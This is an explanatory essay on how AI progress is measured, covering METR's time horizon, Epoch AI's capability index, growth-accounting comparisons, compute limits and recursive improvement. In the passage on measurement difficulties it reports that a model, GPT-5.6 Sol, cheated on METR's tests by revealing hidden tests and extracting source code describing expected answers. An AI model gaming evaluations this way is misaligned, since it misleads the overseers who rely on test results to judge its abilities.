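Chess ratings and image-recognition scores each measure a single task. Today's language models write software, solve mathematics problems and answer questions on almost any subject, so researchers mainly track their progress with two measures that cover many tasks. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many standard AI tests, called benchmarks. Progress on both measures sped up around 2024 and has not fallen back to its earlier rate. Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up again since, though the company withheld much of the evidence.

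### How the two measures work

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then run a model on the same tasks. The model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^*k*)

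Task length is the time a person needs to do the task, and *k* sets how sharply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when the task length equals the horizon. With a horizon of one hour and *k* = 1, the model succeeds at two-thirds of half-hour tasks and one-third of two-hour tasks. So a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person does in an hour, or that it works for an hour.

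The ECI deals with a different problem. A benchmark usually stays useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI links old and new benchmarks through the models that took several of them, using a formula from educational testing:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has its own difficulty and steepness *a*, and each model has a single ability. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together to match the actual scores as closely as possible. It sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

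### Fast on which scale?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in September 2024. Since then, the best ECI score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI, while the time horizon has risen exponentially. GPT-5 scores 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, and its time horizon is 5.9 doublings longer, at 214 minutes compared with 3.5. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4 ECI points, so 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling about every three and a half months.

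A percentage growth rate makes sense for the time horizon, which has a true zero, but not for the ECI, whose scale depends on the scores Epoch AI chose for two reference models. A rise of 14 points from GPT-5's score of 150 is 9%, but the same progress would be 28% if Epoch AI had set the reference models at 30 and 50. Faster growth on the ECI can therefore only mean more points per year, while for the time horizon it means a shorter doubling time. A straight line on the ECI is steady growth, even though the same progress looks explosive when the time horizon is plotted in minutes.

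*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has a trustworthy scale. Showing that progress is speeding up requires units of equal size, like degrees Celsius, but a benchmark may show only which of two models is better. A small gain in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

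Models crossed the easy stretch of the scale just when progress seemed fastest. The time horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 80 days. From there to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, at 5.3 hours, it doubled every 113 days. Comparisons between single models are noisy, but some of the apparent speed in 2024 may have come from that easy stretch.

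### One frontier instead of 142 countries

Pritchett and Summers could estimate a persistence coefficient from 142 countries. AI has only one frontier, the best score any model has reached by a given date. With a single series, forecasters can't measure how much lasting growth rates vary and compare that with the variation due to luck.

The frontier also grows more smoothly than a typical country's economy, because it can't fall, and when one developer stalls, another takes the record. The economic equivalent would be the income of whichever country is richest at the time.

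AI developers are the closest equivalent to the countries in a study of growth rates. Seven of them released improved models in both of the last two years of Epoch AI's published scores. The table shows how much each developer's best score rose from one August to the next.

| Developer | ECI gain, August 2024–August 2025 | ECI gain, August 2025–August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 21.0 | 11.7 |
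| Alibaba | 19.4 | 11.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek | 17.4 | 12.4 |
| Anthropic | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| Mistral | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Meta | 4.1 | 21.3 |
| Average | 14.7 | 13.0 |

The persistence coefficient across these seven developers is −0.3, or about 0.2 without Meta. Seven cases are too few for an estimate, and errors in the August 2025 scores lower the coefficient, just as errors in output figures would for countries. Still, there is little sign that the developers who gained most in one year also gained most in the next. The average gain fell only slightly.

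That combination is possible because developers' progress is linked, whereas the country regressions roughly assume that countries are independent. Developers read the same research, buy similar chips and hire each other's staff, so a laggard can copy what the leader did last year. Low persistence among developers is therefore no evidence about whether the field's pace will persist, just as a change in which countries grow fastest wouldn't slow world growth.

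Benchmarks are a worse sample for measuring the pace of AI progress because their designers choose tasks that current models mostly fail but that seem within reach. Scores on these tasks are at the steepest part of an S-curve, so nearly every benchmark shows fast progress and then a plateau, whatever the underlying pace.

For these reasons, the best available comparison for the frontier's recent pace is its own past pace. The solar forecast used the same approach, with 33 years of data. The ECI and the time horizon each have a few years of data, only about two of them since reasoning models appeared.

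### The record of the time horizon

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later version, Time Horizon 1.1, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and METR compared the two sets.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
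| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The figure of 196 days for the new version still relies on the old estimates for the three earliest models.)

Both columns show faster progress in later years, and the differences between them show how much the measured pace depends on the choice of tasks. With the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Because GPT-4 is the older model, these changes make the trend line steeper. METR had no strict rule for selecting the added tasks, and it thinks they probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

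Errors in the human times have less effect on the measured pace. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for guesses at how long people would need. A consistent error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast the horizons double. The doubling time could be biased if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, because the long tasks would then seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data.

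By early 2026 the best models were completing most of the tasks. METR had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on five of them. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is well over a year of progress at one doubling every 131 days. With errors that large, a change of pace over a few months would be hard to see.

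Cheating also made the time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard setup. The model found ways to reveal a task's hidden tests, and once extracted source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

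In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the test, and the exponential trend continued (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

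METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks don't have a long record yet, so nobody can say how fast models are improving at them.

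### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI looked for the date at which a change in slope best fit the ECI data up to December 2025, and found a 90% acceleration in April 2024. The same method applied to the time horizon gave a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

Dating a break this way has the same weakness as the country studies, because a search for a break will usually find one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, similar to the one Nagy and colleagues applied to cost laws. It fitted eight curves to the models released by a given date, measured how well each curve predicted the models released in the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon but not of the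 ECI, so that steady progress would be a straight line on both.

Three of the four measures (the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks) showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. The idea of splitting the data this way presumably came from people who had already seen the jump, so the test doesn't remove all hindsight.

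The fourth measure, an index built from machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for those conditions. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, so developers can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

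Several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. If reasoning models brought a single change of slope, the sensible forecast is the new slope, but that forecast will soon be too low if progress is speeding up continuously. Data up to April 2026 were not enough to tell which is happening.

### The Mythos Preview jump

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic also published the model's scores on AECI, the company's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Earlier Claude models lay close to a straight line, and Mythos Preview was far above it.

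Anthropic fitted a change of slope at different models. With the change at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the change at Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. Moving the change by less than three months more than doubled the estimate of the new pace.

Nine days after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, and its score was on the earlier trend line. On Epoch AI's public index, Opus 4.7 scored only one point above Opus 4.6, when the usual trend would have added almost three points between the two releases.

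The slope of 67.4 was likely to shrink because it relied on a jump over just two months. Suppose chance moves each model's score by about 1.5 points, which is in line with Epoch AI's error ranges. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Over two months, this gives the slope a standard deviation of 13 points a year, nearly as large as the old slope. The same errors over ten months would amount to only 2.5 points a year.

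Choosing the break after seeing the jump makes this worse. If a forecaster looks at five separate two-month intervals in which the underlying trend hasn't changed and picks the steepest, the slope will be about 15 points a year too high on average, which would make the trend seem to have doubled. For the same reason, the growth rate of last decade's fastest-growing country is a poor guide to its growth in the next decade.

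Errors of this size can't explain the whole jump, though. Mythos Preview implied a slope 52 points a year above the old one, a difference of four standard deviations. The model really was much better than its predecessor, and Anthropic attributed the gain to human research. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't know whether later models would keep improving at the faster pace.

Opus 4.7's result couldn't establish whether the trend had changed either, because Anthropic must have developed the model at roughly the same time as Mythos Preview, which outsiders believed to be a larger kind of model. The return to the old trend line shows how widely one company's models can scatter around a trend in a single month. Determining whether the trend had changed required more models and more time.

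### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided better evidence in November 2026. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

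Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone can be read as showing a single step up at Mythos, with the same slope before and after it. METR added models that Anthropic had never released, dating each by when most employees could use it. These were the most useful part of the data because they made a lasting change of slope more plausible than a one-time jump. METR got the following estimates from AECI scores.

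| Estimate | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, and that different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty produce the range from 1.1 to 2.9. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no change. According to METR, most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

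METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4 when it included all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Epoch AI's public scores suggest another factor, which is that Anthropic's progress sped up and OpenAI's did not. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year in the 19 months to September 2025 and at a rate of 18.7 points a year in the next ten months, an increase of about 45%. OpenAI's rate fell from 15.0 to 14.1 points a year over the same periods.

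Part of Anthropic's acceleration therefore looks like catching up after a slow stretch. METR recognized that such a stretch could exaggerate the increase. Regression to the mean would make a developer speed up after a poor run even if the industry's pace stayed the same. But the public scores stop in early August and leave out the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate.

The Mythos slope had meanwhile shrunk as expected, from an apparent 4.3 times the old rate to 1.9 times, so about 27% of Anthropic's excess growth remained. That is close to the persistence coefficient for countries, but it's a single case, and METR's estimate still includes the Mythos jump. Placing the break at Opus 4.5, the more cautious choice, had given 1.9 times from the beginning.

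METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share of the acceleration.

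Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR relied on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models instead of testing them itself. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its models, which makes recent differences harder to measure.

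Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not take payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public than METR. In August it said that AI had sped up its research significantly, though less than twofold. A private version of that report put the central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So METR probably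 did not simply repeat a claim Anthropic was eager to make.

### Reverted, persisted or sped up

The public frontier has advanced at a nearly constant pace since the first reasoning models. The best ECI score rose by 14.8 points a year between their release in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. If the frontier had kept only 0.3 of its lead over that earlier rate, as countries' growth rates do, it would have reached about 157 by June 2026. It reached 162.5, within a tenth of a point of where continued growth at 14.8 points a year would have put it.

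Ending the comparison on a record slightly overstates the rate since GPT-5. No public model in Epoch AI's data beat Claude Fable 5 in the next eight weeks, and counting those weeks lowers the rate to 12.7 points a year, which is still far above 6.

Growth in the time horizon may have slowed a little. In Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon for models released from 2024 onward doubled every 89 days, or 4.1 times a year, compared with 1.9 times a year over the whole period from 2019. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is 3.3 doublings a year, which would mean that growth still exceeded the long-run rate by about two-thirds as much as before. But METR had changed the tasks again by then, and the earlier change had moved the doubling time by about as much as this apparent slowdown. The easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes also made growth look faster in the 89-day estimate, so part of the slowdown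 probably never happened.

On tasks that a computer can check, fast AI progress has not fallen back to its earlier rate in the roughly two years since it began. At Anthropic it has more likely than not sped up, by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but public data don't yet show a speedup at OpenAI. Two years is short compared with the nine-year median for booms in national growth, and most countries that grew above 6% for two years would also have looked persistent. Transistors may be a better comparison, since their progress held an exceptional pace for decades while the chip industry kept adding researchers.

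## Growth that comes from added inputs

Chip density kept doubling for decades partly because the industry kept hiring researchers. Growth that depends on adding inputs slows when the additions stop, and some inputs, such as the share of the population with a job, have a ceiling. Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much of a country's growth came from added inputs and how much from using them better. The method also suits AI, where developers have been buying far more computation each year while improving their algorithms.

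### Singapore and South Korea

Growth accounting divides growth among capital (buildings and machines), labour, and a remainder called productivity growth:

output growth = capital's share × capital growth + labour's share × labour growth + productivity growth

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. In a competitive economy, each share is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Economists don't observe productivity growth directly. They calculate it by subtracting the other two terms from output growth, so it also contains the errors in those terms.

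*The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young, working paper 1994, journal version 1995) makes these calculations for the four fastest-growing economies of East Asia.

| 1966–90 | Output growth | Capital growth | Labour growth | Labour's share | Productivity growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 8.5% | 11.5% | 5.7% | 47% | −0.3% |
| South Korea (without farming) | 10.4% | 13.7% | 6.4% | 68% | 1.6% |
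| Taiwan (without farming) | 9.1% | 12.3% | 5.1% | 71% | 1.9% |
| Hong Kong (1966–91) | 7.3% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 63% | 2.3% |

In Singapore, capital contributed 0.53 × 11.5 = 6.1 percentage points of growth and labour contributed 0.47 × 5.7 = 2.7 points. Together they contributed 8.8 points, slightly more than the country's total growth. The other three had respectable productivity growth, but France, West Germany, Italy and Japan had all managed 3% or more in the decades after the war.

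Much of the growth in inputs could happen only once. The share of Singapore's population in work rose from 27% to 51%, which by itself added 2.6 percentage points a year to growth in output per person, and that share can't double again. Investment rose from 11% of GDP in 1960 to 47% in 1984, and the share of workers with at least some secondary education rose from 16% to 66%. Young wrote in his acknowledgements that Singapore's government, which supplied much of the data, disagreed with most of his analysis and all of his conclusions.

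*The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (Krugman, 1994) brought the argument to a wide audience. It compared East Asia with the Soviet Union, which had also grown fast by mobilizing inputs, and attributed the region's growth to "perspiration" rather than "inspiration". Krugman argued that growth would have to slow once everyone who could work was working and investment could not rise any further as a share of national income.

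Some economists disputed the productivity figures. Yasuba (2001), in *Beyond Krugman's Myth of Asia's Miracle*, argued that productivity growth in the region was not low if properly interpreted. Chang-Tai Hsieh argued in 2002 that if Singapore had accumulated capital without becoming more productive, the return on capital should have fallen, and Hsieh found that it had not. Estimating productivity from wages and returns instead of quantities raised Singapore's figure by more than two points a year. Young's own checks found that South Korea's estimated productivity growth varied between 1.2% and 1.9%, depending on the capital stock assumed at the start of the record.

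The accounts also don't identify causes. Higher productivity attracts capital by making investment more profitable, but growth accounting attributes the resulting growth to capital. In the standard growth model, once investment and employment stop rising as shares of the economy, output per worker grows at the rate of productivity growth divided by labour's share of income. For South Korea, that is 1.6% ÷ 0.68, or about 2.4% a year.

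Growth accounting correctly predicted that growth would slow after the booms, but it predicted the size of the slowdown poorly. South Korea still grew at 4.4% a year per person, well above 2.4%. Singapore's income per person has since passed that of the United States, although Krugman had expected these economies not to overtake the West. Many people took the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 as proof that Krugman was right, but the crisis was a run on banks and currencies, not the gradual slowdown that growth accounting predicts.

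### Computation, spending and chips

For AI, the equivalent of output is effective computation:

effective computation = training computation × algorithmic multiplier

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic progress raises the multiplier on that number, so a developer needs fewer operations for the same performance. Because training computation and the multiplier are multiplied together, their logarithmic growth rates add, as the terms do in Young's accounts.

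Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Developers can get more computation by spending more or by buying better chips. Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and Epoch AI has estimated that chip performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about threefold a year, which is less than the four- to fivefold estimate, probably because the estimates cover different models and chips. On either figure, most of the growth came from spending. Chips can keep improving for a long time, but spending on one product can't grow faster than the economy indefinitely.

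### Reinforcement learning as a one-time shift

Developers have also changed how they divide their computation. They first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Before 2024, nearly all the computation went to pretraining. If reinforcement learning rose from 1% to 50% of a fixed budget in two years, its computation would grow sevenfold a year, but after that it could at most double. The rise in Singapore's employment was similar.

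The gains from this shift were large. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) published Anthropic's losses and compared them with OpenAI's. According to the Chinese AI news site 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. OpenAI's later o3 gained another 6.5 points with hardly any further improvement in loss. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

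In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic's recent acceleration, like OpenAI's earlier one, may have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. If the frontier had sped up twice for separate reasons, it should now be moving at four times its original pace, but it isn't.

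A one-time shift should eventually wear off, but OpenAI's faster pace has lasted about two years, so something may have replaced the early gains. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's finding that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–25, without a matching speedup in its capability scores. That would fit gains from better pretraining replacing those from reinforcement learning, but researchers have not agreed on an explanation.

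A sudden increase in model size is another one-time gain. Todd noted that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. If training computation rose in the same proportion, the jump would have used up 14 months of growth at a rate of fourfold a year. It would raise capability immediately without increasing how fast capability can grow afterwards.

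### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is what remains in these accounts after subtracting the contribution of added inputs, as productivity growth was in Singapore's. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts models on a common scale of ability and combines their scores with estimates of their training computation. According to Epoch AI's summary, the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

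Other estimates range widely. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues, covering only pretraining from 2012 to 2023, found about threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated 3.5-fold from METR's time horizons, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 37-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025. It measured something different, because it followed the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation, and reaching a level is easier once others have done so.

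Errors in measuring the other inputs end up in the remainder. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of engineers who work hard to keep ever larger groups of chips busy. If they succeed, each chip is used only as efficiently as before, so an outside estimate counts the whole gain as added computation and none of it as better methods.

Outsiders' estimates of training computation can also be wrong. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had repeated a guess of 10²⁷ for Mythos Preview, which would have been roughly on the long-run trend. If outsiders' estimates went from accurate to three times too high over three years, a measured algorithmic gain of sixfold a year would really have been almost ninefold.

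Kaplan concluded that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, so much so that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations. Ho and colleagues' figure supports a weaker claim. With computation growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, algorithms account for 56% of the growth, measured in logarithms. For the same sixfold gain to account for 80%, computation would have to be growing only about 1.6-fold a year.

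That may be true of Anthropic but not of the industry. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. Anthropic's statement also covers only "most" Claude models, and the commentator Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more compute. Anthropic's own estimates of algorithmic progress would help settle this, but the company removed them from METR's public assessment.

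### If computation slows down

If growth in training computation drops from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year while algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, effective computation grows ninefold a year instead of 24-fold. The natural logarithm of the annual growth factor falls from 3.18 to 2.20, or by 31%. The fall would be 39% if algorithms improved threefold a year, and 24% if they improved 16-fold.

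These figures assume that algorithms improve at the same pace whatever happens to computation. But researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Kaplan still called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Whitfill and colleagues therefore assume that algorithmic progress depends on the computation available for experiments:

growth rate of algorithms ∝ *A*^(−β) × *E*^λ

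*A* is the algorithmic multiplier and *E* is computation for experiments. The first factor shrinks as *A* rises, because ideas get harder to find. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if *E* grows fast enough to offset this, which requires

growth rate of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental computation

With the ratio of 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI, fourfold growth in experimental computation supports algorithmic gains of about 3.7-fold a year. If growth in all computation halves, growth in algorithms and the time horizon also halves. Whitfill and colleagues also modeled a case in which research staff matter and their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. In that case, halving the growth of computation cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

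The table applies these versions to a slowdown from fourfold to 1.5-fold, starting from the recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Assumption | Fall in growth of the time horizon | New doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms keep improving sixfold a year | 31% | 5.2 months |
| Algorithms depend on computation and staff | 61% | 9 months |
| Algorithms depend on computation alone | 71% | 12 months |

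Whether algorithmic progress depends on experiments matters more here than its exact rate. Whitfill and colleagues tested another part of the model, the link between training computation and the time horizon. They used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the models differed mainly in computation. Within these families, a tenfold increase in computation lengthened the horizon about 2.8-fold. The relation was fairly steady but flattened among the largest models. If the flattening is real, slower growth in computation delays progress even more.

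Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives another reason to think that experiments matter. METR had attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli used a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45. He argued that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more computation for them to use, and that counting this computation separately brings AI's share below 50%. But Tadepalli inferred the extra computation from incentives, and the exponents are one forecaster's choice.

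Slower growth in computing power could also make some existing algorithms less useful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, so part of measured algorithmic progress depends on training runs getting bigger. Davidson suspects this part is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, but has no company data to confirm it.

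### Why one of the model's authors trusts straight lines

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computation slows around 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. In its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected a milder slowdown, because developers would respond to scarce computation by investing more in algorithms.

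Joel Becker, who co-wrote the slowdown paper, doubts that the slowdown will much affect the next milestones. In the post *Straight lines on graphs*, on the joelbkr blog, Becker writes that people usually start out suspicious of straight trend lines and come to trust them after seeing the lines prove more accurate than their own guesses. Becker also argues more specifically that some algorithmic progress may not need more computation, that AI systems may add enough research labour to outweigh the shortage of it, and that capabilities are rising so fast that remarkable milestones may arrive before growth in computation slows.

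The last reason has become stronger. The model started from a doubling time of seven months, and the recent doubling time is about half that. By late 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Tasks that take a working month are two doublings further. At the recent pace that would take about seven months, which is well before 2028.

That faster pace also fits the model poorly. The model assumes that the time horizon and computation both grew at constant rates, so a faster-growing horizon should require faster-growing computation. Under the relation from Llama and Qwen, a doubling time of 3.6 months requires effective computation to grow about 160-fold a year. If training computation still grows fourfold, algorithms must supply a factor of 40, far more than Ho and colleagues' factor of six. Becker suspects that part of the acceleration comes from the choice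 of tasks, since developers increasingly train models on the kind of automatically checkable work that METR tests. If so, the factor of 40 overstates how fast algorithms are improving overall, and progress on other kinds of work may be closer to the old pace.

### Power, chips and money

Physical limits on a single training run still look distant. Sevilla and colleagues, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), judged electric power the tightest constraint, followed by chip production, and thought that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030. That is 2,000 times 10²⁶, a level most of this year's Claude models stayed below. A developer that started at 10²⁶ and made its runs four times larger each year would take five and a half years to reach 2 × 10²⁹.

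The total supply of computation is a nearer limit, because developers need it for experiments and serving customers as well as training. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training takes only a tenth of OpenAI's research computation. New chips also arrive slowly. Nesov estimated in *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform* that data centres will not install most units of a large Nvidia system, announced for 2027, until 2029. Edelman and Ho argued in 2025 that lead times get longer as projects get bigger, which would slow the growth of computation even if money were plentiful.

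There may not be enough money to keep scaling up training runs. If the cost of a run grows 2.4-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $80 billion in five years. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that OpenAI faced stagnant revenue and expected to burn $45 billion in cash, and that Anthropic had been paying a premium for short-term computing contracts. Investors have covered such costs so far, but they are more likely to keep doing so if revenue grows too.

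Developers may also slow down on purpose. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心. If computation is growing fourfold a year, a single six-week delay lowers it by about 15% at any later date but leaves the growth rate unchanged. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, which could restrain growth for longer. Kaplan objected that developers would respond by putting more computation into reinforcement learning, so a limit on one input might mostly change which input grows.

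## Recursive improvement and growth that raises its own rate

AI developers may soon be able to produce their own research labour, though they still have to buy chips and electricity. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If better AI does more research, and that research produces better AI, progress could keep speeding up instead of slowing toward an average rate. This loop, called recursive improvement, is the strongest reason to doubt that countries' growth records apply to AI.

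### When research effort grows with its own results

The usual starting point is an equation from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on growth:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

This is the previous section's equation for algorithmic progress, with total research effort, *R*, in place of computation for experiments. *A*, the algorithmic multiplier, represents software quality, and *c* is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, but λ is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once *A* has quadrupled.

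With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows whenever β is positive, which is why chipmakers had to keep hiring. Now suppose that AI can do all the research. If better software halves the computation that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so *R* rises in step with *A*. The equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

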